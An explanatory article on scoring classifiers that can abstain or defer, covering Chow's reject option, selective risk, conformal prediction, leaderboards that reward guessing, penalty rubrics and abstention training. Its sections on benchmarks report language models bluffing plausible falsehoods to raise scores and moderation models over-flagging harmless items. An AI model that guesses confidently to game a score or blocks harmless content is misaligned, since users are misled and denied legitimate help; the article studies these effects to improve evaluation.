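# Scoring classifiers that can abstain or defer: expected utility, unsafe alerts and realistic actions

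## Classifiers, decisions and the option not to decide

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one class from a fixed list. It might label a skin lesion benign or malignant, a message permitted or abusive, or a parcel harmless or hazardous. Some classifiers also have a reject option, which lets them return no class and either leave the case open or pass it to a person. This option is attractive where an unchecked wrong decision does much more harm than a delay, as in medical diagnosis or security screening. It also makes the system harder to score, because the value of withholding a decision depends on what happens to the case next.

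### From a score to an action

Most classifiers compute a number before they assign a class. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey of the field by Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), distinguishes a plain classifier, which outputs a class, from a probabilistic classifier, which outputs a probability for every class. A probabilistic parcel scanner might return 0.93 for "hazardous" and 0.07 for "harmless". Someone must then choose a rule that turns these probabilities into an action. The usual rule is a threshold, a cut-off between actions. For example, the scanner could raise an alert when the probability of "hazardous" is at least 0.5 and clear the parcel otherwise.

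"Hazardous" is the parcel's true class, and "alert" is an action the system takes. Ordinary tests don't separate the two because they allow exactly one action per class, so one word can name both. One word is no longer enough when the system has three actions and the parcels still have only two classes.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the cases for every pairing of true class and output. Take a hypothetical day on which the scanner screens 1,000 parcels, 100 of them hazardous, with a single threshold at 0.5:

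| True class | Alert | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Harmless | 28 | 872 | 900 |

The scanner is right on 954 parcels, an accuracy of 95.4 percent. Accuracy doesn't show that the scanner let through 18 hazardous parcels, nearly a fifth of the hazardous ones, and it counts each of these misses the same as a false alarm.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the scanner gives 60 parcels a probability of 0.9, about 54 of them should be hazardous. A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. On this day 100 of the 1,000 parcels are hazardous, so a scanner that returned 0.10 for every parcel would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish hazardous parcels from safe ones. Calibration still matters for withholding decisions, because a cut-off at 0.8 can be read as an 80 percent chance of hazard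 only if about 80 percent of the parcels that score 0.8 are hazardous.

The simplest way to add a third action is to add a second threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a scheme with two cut-offs: below the lower one the system gives the negative answer, above the upper one the positive answer, and in between it passes. An engineer can fit both cut-offs to an existing classifier without retraining it. Suppose the parcel scanner now clears at 0.2 or below, alerts at 0.8 or above, and sends everything in between to a human inspector:

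| True class | Alert | Clear | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| Harmless | 6 | 836 | 58 |

The automatic mistakes have dropped from 46 to 10, but the inspector now has to check 100 parcels, 64 of which the single threshold would have handled correctly.

### Four outputs that look alike

When a classifier abstains, it makes no decision and a stated default applies. The default usually gets too little attention, though it determines whether abstaining is safe. For example, abstaining on a parcel that contains a bomb is safe if undecided parcels stay in the warehouse, but has the same effect as clearing it if they travel on with the rest. Theoretical work tends to represent these consequences with a single loss value. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) adds an output numbered *n* +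 1 to the *n* real classes to represent abstention. It assigns a loss of 0 to a correct class, 1 to a wrong class, and *c*, a value between the two, to the extra output. Because the extra output never equals the true class, an abstention never counts as correct, whatever the value of *c*.

Deferral hands the case to a particular person or system, who then decides, at some cost and with some error rate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) accordingly treats it as a routing or escalation decision, something more than abstention. *Learning To Help* (2024) complains that earlier papers seldom asked what happens after a rejection, and that they either treated it as one more label or assumed a perfect expert. The complaint is fair to much of the literature but not to all of it, since Madras and colleagues had already modeled a fallible decision-maker downstream. In their account the loss on a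 case with true class *y* is

$$(1-s)\,\ell(y,\text{model}) + s\,\ell(y,\text{person}),$$

where *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides, and ℓ is the loss from a given decision. Plain rejection puts a constant in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that it is the special case of deferral in which the person does equally well on every case, as an infallible one would.

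Real experts are not equally accurate on every case. For example, a model that detects melanoma may be poor at the non-pigmented form. Uncertainty alone would suggest passing those lesions to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) likewise trains a model to adapt to the particular expert it defers to, so that the pair does better than either would alone. In the parcel scanner example, whether deferral helps depends on the inspector's accuracy. If the inspector errs on 10 of the 100 deferred parcels, scanner and inspector together make 20 mistakes, against 46 for the scanner alone. If the inspector errs on 40, they make 50, so deferral makes things worse even before counting the inspector's pay.

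An "unknown" class differs from abstention because it can be the correct answer. Suppose a plant-identification test includes photographs of species missing from the model's list, and botanists have labeled those photographs "not on the list". A model that returns "not on the list" for one of them is correct and should get full credit. If it returns the same answer for a common daisy, which is on the list, it has made an ordinary error. Scoring both answers as abstentions would deny the model credit for the first and excuse its mistake on the second. A system can have separate outputs for "none of the listed species" and "no decision".

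A chatbot that refuses on policy grounds, for example by declining to explain the synthesis of a nerve agent, may well have the answer. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and list three grounds for it: the question has no answer, the model is not confident enough, or the answer would conflict with human values. In their scheme, any one of these can be enough for a full refusal. This grouping makes sense for chatbot designers, whose users see much the same message each time, but it complicates scoring. A better-informed model should abstain less often from uncertainty, while its policy refusals should stay the same, and a single abstention rate cannot show which of the two has changed. Wen and colleagues also note that conflicts with human values are hard to express in terms of model confidence.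 In a system that screens requests, refusing is the action that goes with the class "hazardous". It takes effect at once, with no person checking it, so it belongs among the automatic decisions.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of abstention by why the classifier is at risk of error. Ambiguity rejection applies to cases that lie between classes, and novelty rejection applies to cases unlike any in the training data.

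A block whose density on the scanner fits both cheese and plastic explosive is ambiguous. More training images of the same kind will not resolve the ambiguity, because the two classes overlap in everything the scanner measures. Sarcasm creates similar ambiguity in content moderation. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the example of a model that abstains on sarcastic or humorous messages so that the human moderator can concentrate on those. As an example of novelty, Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds its prediction for patients younger than any in its training data. Those patients may have common conditions, so a novel case need not belong to an "unknown" class. Novelty also comes from broken sensors, gradual changes in the incoming cases, and inputs that an adversary has built to mislead the model.

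The distinction matters in practice because a threshold on the class probability catches ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between the classes and, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, hold no information about how usual an input is. A strange object far from the boundary can therefore get a probability of 0.99. Catching it takes a separate check on how closely the case resembles the training data. The test set also needs to include novel cases, because an evaluator cannot measure novelty rejection on familiar ones alone.

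Conformal prediction can reject both ambiguous and novel cases in a single step. It compares a new case with past examples and keeps every label that would not make the case look too unusual, at an error level ε that the user picks. With two classes, the resulting set can hold one label, both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) accepts single labels, counts a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and counts an empty set as a novelty rejection. In the strictest form of conformal prediction, the set contains the true label with probability 1 − ε.

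That guarantee is easy to misread because it applies to the sets, not to the accepted decisions. A set that holds both labels is never wrong. If ε is 5 percent and half the parcels get both labels while none gets an empty set, every error falls in the other half, and the error rate among accepted parcels is 10 percent. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate. The guarantee also assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. Drift breaks that assumption, so the guarantee is least reliable when the concern is that new cases differ from old ones.

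### From bank checks to coverage and risk

The reject option came out of office automation. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on documents such as bank checks. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gives the machine *c* possible characters but *c* + 1 possible decisions, because it can also reject. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits the paper with the first use of rejection in classification. The paper already separates true classes from actions and attaches a loss to every pairing of the two. The loss is highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. It can also differ between misreadings, since reading a four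 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

Chow returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970, in the same collection). The machine withholds its decision when its highest class probability falls below a cut-off that depends on the losses assigned to each outcome, and the rejected item is rescanned or inspected manually. This would now be called deferral, although Chow gives every rejection the same loss and leaves out the inspector's mistakes. Chow also observed that rejections usually outnumber the errors they prevent, because some rejected items would have been read correctly. The parcel scanner's rejections, for example, prevented 36 wrong decisions but also 64 correct ones.

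More than fifty years after Chow's first paper, most researchers were still adding reject mechanisms to one learning method or another, and few asked how good such a mechanism could be. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, renamed the subject "selective classification" and recast it as a trade-off between two quantities, coverage and risk. Coverage is the action rate, the share of all cases that the system decides automatically. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases alone. Write *f*(*X*) for the class that the classifier would name for a case *X* whose true class is *Y*. Let *g*(*X*) be 1 if the system decides the case and 0 if it withholds, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Then, with E for the average over all cases,

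$$\text{action rate } \phi = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk } R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

The scanner with two thresholds decides 900 of 1,000 parcels and gets 10 of them wrong, so its action rate is 0.90 and its selective risk is 10/900, or 1.1 percent.

Leaving out the division by φ gives the generalized risk, wrong automatic decisions as a share of all cases, here 1.0 percent. Chow's "error rate" of 1970 is this quantity, so the term can mean different things in different papers. The two risks are close at a high action rate, but a system that decides a tenth of its cases and gets a fifth of those wrong has a generalized risk of 2 percent and a selective risk of 20 percent.

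Risk and coverage mean little separately. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything (strictly, the formula then gives zero divided by zero). It makes more sense to ask for the highest coverage at a stated risk, such as 2 percent, or for the whole curve of achievable pairs. Their theorems cover the noise-free setting, in which some rule in the family under consideration classifies every case perfectly, so the only reason to withhold a decision is a shortage of training data. Even in this setting, a guarantee of no errors can force the system to reject everything. They construct a distribution of cases where this happens for classifiers that separate the classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. For other distributions, including any finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the same guarantee requires far fewer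 rejections.

Selective risk also does not measure performance on the cases that the system withheld. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat those cases as missing data and ask how the classifier would have performed had it not been allowed to abstain. This matters if the hidden predictions serve as a backup, for instance when no inspector is available. Someone with access to the scanner's scores can calculate that it would have been right on 64 of the 100 withheld parcels. An outsider who sees only the released decisions cannot calculate this if the system always withholds on the same inputs, because its hidden predictions on those inputs could be arbitrarily bad.

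## Why a score that forces an answer rewards guessing

Most leaderboards for language models, and many for classifiers, use forced prediction, which counts any case the model doesn't answer as wrong. A developer who wants a high rank should therefore always have the model guess rather than abstain, and the more dangerous of two systems can rank first as a result.

A hypothetical factory's sensors send 1,000 equipment readings, 100 of them from machines in a hazardous state. Model A either raises an alert for each reading or clears it. Model B can also defer a reading to an engineer.

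| Model | True class | Alert | Clear | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| A | Safe | 40 | 860 | 0 |
| B | Hazardous | 78 | 2 | 20 |
| B | Safe | 10 | 820 | 70 |

A leaderboard that counts deferrals as errors gives Model A 95.0 percent and Model B 89.8 percent. But 90 of Model B's 102 errors are deferrals. Model B makes 12 wrong automatic decisions, compared with Model A's 50, and clears 2 hazardous readings, compared with Model A's 10. The engineers would have to get 38 of the 90 deferred readings wrong before they and Model B together made as many mistakes as Model A.

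Model B even scores lower than a program that clears all 1,000 readings, which would score 90.0 percent because 900 are safe. A rule like this that ignores its input is called a null policy, and a useful model ought to beat it. Model B's developers could improve its ranking by having it clear the 90 readings it now defers. Since 70 of those are safe, accuracy would rise to 96.8 percent, ahead of Model A, but the number of hazardous readings cleared would rise from 2 to 22.

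### Why guessing always pays

Suppose a test gives one point for the correct class and nothing for either a wrong class or a withheld decision. A model faces a case with *k* possible classes and gives class *i* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. Naming class *i* earns *p*<sub>*i*</sub> points on average, and withholding earns 0. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the largest of them is at least 1/*k*, so

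$$\max_i p_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k} \;>\; 0.$$

Naming the most likely class therefore has a higher expected score than withholding, however unsure the model is. Even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, a guess can't score worse than withholding, because on any single case a guess earns 0 or 1 and a withheld decision earns 0. Game theorists call a choice with this property a dominant strategy.

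A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing, and the size of the penalty determines how confident the model should be before it answers. With only two classes, the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining has the higher expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the reward for a right one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this argument to explain why chatbots keep stating plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. OpenAI's plain-language summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. Guessing September 10 gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while answering "I don't know"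 earns nothing.

Free-text answers complicate the proof slightly because there is no fixed list of classes. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) treat the model as uncertain about which responses the grader will accept. They assume that the number of plausible responses is finite and that the grader always accepts at least one of them, but never "I don't know". Some response must then have a positive chance of acceptance, so its expected score is higher than that of abstaining. They also argue that there will always be questions on which the model has to guess or abstain. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

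The proof concerns a model that maximizes its score. Whether training produces such a model is an empirical question, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested fairly directly in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained three language models on factual questions with two different rewards. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, as a forced-prediction leaderboard does. The other subtracted points for mistakes. They then scored all the models with a penalty for mistakes. On both question sets, each model did worse after training with the first reward than with the second, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question on a scale where a right answer is worth one point more than a wrong one. The comparison favors the second reward because it matches the final score, but it does show that models learn the behavior they are rewarded for.

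### How many benchmarks score this way

Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent language-model leaderboards in June 2025 and the ten benchmarks behind them. Only one of the ten, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there a bluff may score higher. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user is "poor" and gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

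The other nine include SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems on which a broken fix and an admission of doubt both score zero, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always assigns its answers 0 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated.

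Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same structure in four older benchmarks. On the two with four-way multiple-choice questions, random guessing scores 25 percent on average, while declining every question scores 0. Both surveys cover general-purpose tests of language models, so they don't show how often other tests, such as those of medical imaging systems, force an answer.

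### Writing the penalty into the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, found in school exams and in Chow's work on character recognition. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric". For example, a question might specify that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model should then answer only if it gives its answer more than a 75 percent chance of being correct. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, it should always guess. When the penalty isn't stated, a cautious model may score worse simply because it answers as if the penalty were higher than it is.

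They illustrate this with two OpenAI models, the newer GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once in the usual way and once with an instruction to guess. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
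| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In the usual format, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes nearly four times as many mistakes. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score in the usual format came from abstaining and not from a lack of knowledge. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so roughly nine in ten of the answers it had withheld were wrong. OpenAI had earlier published somewhat different figures for the same two models, with GPT-5-mini abstaining on 52 percent of questions, but they show the same pattern.

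In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a leaderboard would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this in February 2026 on four models that were then at the frontier. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it. "Net score" means correct answers minus wrong ones.

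| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

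The safeguard lowers all four scores under ordinary accuracy, so a developer who wants a high ranking would leave it out, but it raises all four under an open rubric, whether or not mistakes are penalized.

The small gains in the third column are less impressive than they look because they come from a different procedure. When mistakes carry no penalty, the model is instructed never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The second column also shows that a penalty makes the safeguard worthwhile even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. The better evidence for open rubrics is that models adapted to them without any safeguard. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the question stated the penalty, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess.

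The models didn't adapt enough to high penalties. At 3 and 9 points per mistake, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing.

### How a penalty changes the ranking

The creators of SimpleQA published the shares of correct, wrong and unattempted answers for eight models, so anyone can recompute the ranking under a penalty. Ravikumar did this for penalties of 1 and 2 points per wrong answer. The models date from 2024 and the table is useful only as arithmetic. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and ranks are in parentheses:

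| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
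| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| Answer nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but drops to sixth at a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempts only a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of 2, the two least accurate models rank first and second. Answering nothing would score higher than every model at both penalties, because none of them correctly answers even half of the questions it attempts.

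When every model is too inaccurate for the stated penalty, the score mostly rewards abstaining, so the table doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet is the best of these models. With a lighter penalty of 0.6 points, four of the eight would score better than answering nothing. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, along with the abstention rate. The models also weren't told of any penalty, so the table can't show how they would have behaved under one.

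At least one live leaderboard already scores this way. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge scored from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. At the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported positive scores for four of 40 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13 and Claude 4.1 Opus next at 4.8. A program that refused every question would have scored 0, matching or beating the other 36 models.

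The same leaderboard also ranks models by accuracy and by hallucination rate, and these rankings have had different leaders. In one set of Artificial Analysis standings, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent. In another, the lowest hallucination rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question. Those standings are now out of date, because Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, with results for 86 models, after removing questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, so a drop from an older score doesn't mean that a model got worse.

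### Similar accuracies, different mistakes

Content moderation is closer to the factory example, since the model flags or passes each item and the two possible mistakes do different kinds of harm. Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), combined seven public safety tests into a single forced choice between "flag" and "do not flag". Each test contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Four of the general-purpose models had accuracies within four points of each other:

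| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |

On 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful posts, Gemma would wrongly flag 272 and miss 75, while gpt-4.1-mini would wrongly flag 57 and miss 249. A platform for children and a forum for political debate would probably choose different models, but accuracy doesn't help either of them decide because it counts both kinds of error equally.

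Hu highlights a more extreme pair, Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85 percent of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54 percent of harmful ones. They are weaker evidence against accuracy as a measure, because a buyer would have rejected both for their accuracies of 53.6 and 67.8 percent. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for the two options, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of twelve trials, all of them with Gemma or OLMo, so part of Gemma's tendency to flag may be a preference for the first option. The contrast between gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracies are less than a percentage point apart, doesn't depend on Gemma.

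Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Half of Hu's items are harmful, but on most platforms harmful posts are much rarer. If one post in ten is harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the general-purpose models that Hu compared on that measure. It beats Qwen2.5-32B, even though its accuracy on the balanced test is nearly 19 points lower. OLMo seldom flags anything, which works well when harmful posts are rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

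### The case for forcing an answer

One advantage of forced prediction is that every model is scored on the same cases. Model B is wrong on 12 of the 910 readings it decides, a selective risk of 1.3 percent, and Model A is wrong on 5.0 percent of all 1,000. But the 90 readings that Model B deferred were probably the hard ones. If 38 of Model A's 50 mistakes fell on those 90, the two models would be equally accurate on the other 910. The table of counts can't rule this out. A test that made both models decide all 1,000 readings would show which one classifies better.

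Forced prediction also lets the evaluator avoid stating how bad each kind of mistake is. Ravikumar's table has a different winner at each penalty, so the choice of penalty decides the result. Kalai and colleagues concede that the value of a response is subjective and depends on the context. But an evaluator who reports accuracy has still made an unstated judgment about that value, because accuracy gives the same penalty to a hazard marked safe, a false alert and a deferral. Hardly any factory would agree to that.

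A third argument is that deployers can add the caution themselves. A factory with ten engineers on duty can defer more readings than a factory with one, and neither needs the developer to choose a cut-off. This is a good argument for forced predictions that come with a score for each case. Hu publishes the decision and, where available, the confidence score for every item, so a moderator can see what happens if people review the less confident half. For Gemma, the error rate on the remaining half falls from 17.3 to 8.4 percent. For OLMo it falls only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent, because OLMo's confidence predicts its mistakes less well. The overall accuracies don't show this difference. Some vendors withhold the scores that a deployer would need. The interface to gpt-5.4-mini, for example, doesn't expose the probabilities behind its decisions, so a deployer has only the confidence expressed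 in the model's text output.

Changing the format also has drawbacks. Ravikumar acknowledges that new scores are not comparable with years of old ones. Kalai and colleagues admit that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a test without a stated rubric is more realistic in that respect. Their proposal still allows forced prediction, since a stated rubric with a penalty of zero is a forced test in which the model is told to guess. GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini only when it had not been told to guess.

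### Can training fix the problem without new scores?

Ravikumar considers scoring reform necessary, even though developers have taught models to admit ignorance while the main leaderboards stayed the same. GPT-5-mini, for example, left 63 percent of SimpleQA unanswered. Ravikumar accepts that ordinary post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) has narrowed the gap, and takes seriously the objection that such training could make changing the leaderboards unnecessary.

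For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. They created some of the mathematics questions by deleting necessary information from solvable problems. A second language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

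The researchers followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of post-training. The early stages, in which the model imitates good replies and then learns from preferences between replies, improved abstention on most kinds of question but worsened it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct results, reduced abstention. Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Their chains of thought often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer.

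Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two pairs are a small sample, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. The pattern still fits the guessing argument, because a reward given only for correct answers is a forced-prediction score used in training. The researchers suspect that such a reward biases models toward confident answers.

Training can also use a different reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to follow a target stated in the prompt, such as "be right on at least 80 percent of the questions you answer". For a target *p*, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p*/(1 − *p*), so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *p*. An earlier team had tried the same reward, but its model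 did not adjust to the target.

He and colleagues traced that failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. At a target of 50 percent, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the step leaves them unchanged. At a target of 90 percent, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the step also turns them into 1 and −1, and the heavier penalty has no extra effect. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and most groups had only one or two. He and colleagues dropped the division. To keep the heaviest penalties from destabilizing the training, they also gradually shrank the rewards for high targets as training went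 on.

The resulting model responded to its instructions. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions on which a version with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19 to about 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. When the prompt required an answer every time, a larger version did about as well as the same model with ordinary training, averaging 52.4 percent against 52.3 percent.

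So the objection is partly right, because a developer can train a cautious model without waiting for any leaderboard to change. But He and colleagues did so by penalizing wrong answers in the training reward, which is the same reform applied to training instead of the leaderboard. On a leaderboard without an instruction to guess, their model would still lose points for every abstention.

The larger model also missed its targets on the hard factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was on average 37 percentage points below the target, when the targets averaged only 45 percent, and it would have scored better by answering nothing.

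Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. Their twelve main runs used a much smaller training set, and none of the changes they compared gave a clear improvement. They did better by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was correct. The selector released only the answers that cleared a threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 30.9 percent of questions, compared with 20.2 percent for a filter that used the original model's own confidence. The error rate among released answers was 14.5 percent, down from 23.0 percent with the filter. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the confidence filter on average without being readjusted. However, 43 percent of the answers it released were wrong by automatic grading, and it scored slightly lower than answering nothing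 would have.

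## Choosing the actions a safety-critical classifier may take

The value of a withheld decision depends on what happens to the case next, so the list of actions should be based on what can happen in the workplace where the classifier will run. In the factory example, a machine can keep running or stop, an engineer can inspect it, or a technician can measure it again with a handheld instrument. Two outputs that lead to the same event are the same action, even if the developer gives them different names.

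### Six actions and what to specify for each

Most workflows need some subset of six actions: act automatically, clear automatically, defer to a named reviewer, ask for more data, issue a provisional warning, or fall back to a safe default. For each one, the evaluator should write down what happens next, who receives the case, by when, at what cost, and what applies if nobody responds. Here is how that might look for the factory, with invented deadlines:

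| Action | What happens next | Who receives the reading | By when | Cost | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act (alert) | The machine stops and the area empties | Repair crew | At once | Lost output, a call-out | The machine stays off |
| Clear | The machine keeps running | Nobody | No deadline | None if safe, a possible accident if not | The machine keeps running |
| Defer | The machine runs while an engineer checks it | Engineer on duty | 10 minutes | Engineer's time, risk while waiting | The machine shuts down |
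| Ask for more data | A technician measures again | Technician, then the model | 20 minutes | Technician's time, risk while waiting | The reading goes to the engineer |
| Provisional warning | A light comes on at the machine | Machine operator | 5 minutes | Operator's attention | The machine shuts down |
| Safe default | The machine shuts down | Shift supervisor | End of shift | Lost output | The machine stays off |

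The last column often exposes gaps in a design. If the engineer goes home at six, every deferral during the night becomes a shutdown ten minutes later. Requests for more data need a limit, because a sensor with a loose cable could otherwise trigger the same request all night. A provisional warning differs from an automatic alert only if a person can overrule it in time. If the operator ignores the light and the machine shuts down, the warning has become an automatic alert with a five-minute delay. If the rule is to keep running instead, the evaluator should count the ignored warning as an automatic clearance.

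*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) shows how to write such rules down. The benchmark gives software agents 72 business tasks, and in most of them the agents aren't allowed to see all the relevant documents. The rules for each task state whether the agent may give a partial answer or must withhold it. An agent that lacks documents should also report which area it couldn't see, which required item is missing and which of its claims this affects. In one task, the visible memos support going ahead cautiously with a transaction, but a hidden annex records an uninsured liability. The correct response is to make no recommendation and name the missing annex.

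Tallam also ran a scripted program that always answered and attached a warning when documents were missing. It never labeled an incomplete answer as complete, but its answers scored only 58 to 67 percent because it answered even when the rules required it to withhold. Using a provisional warning in place of blocking can therefore cause errors, so the rules for each case have to state which of the two applies.

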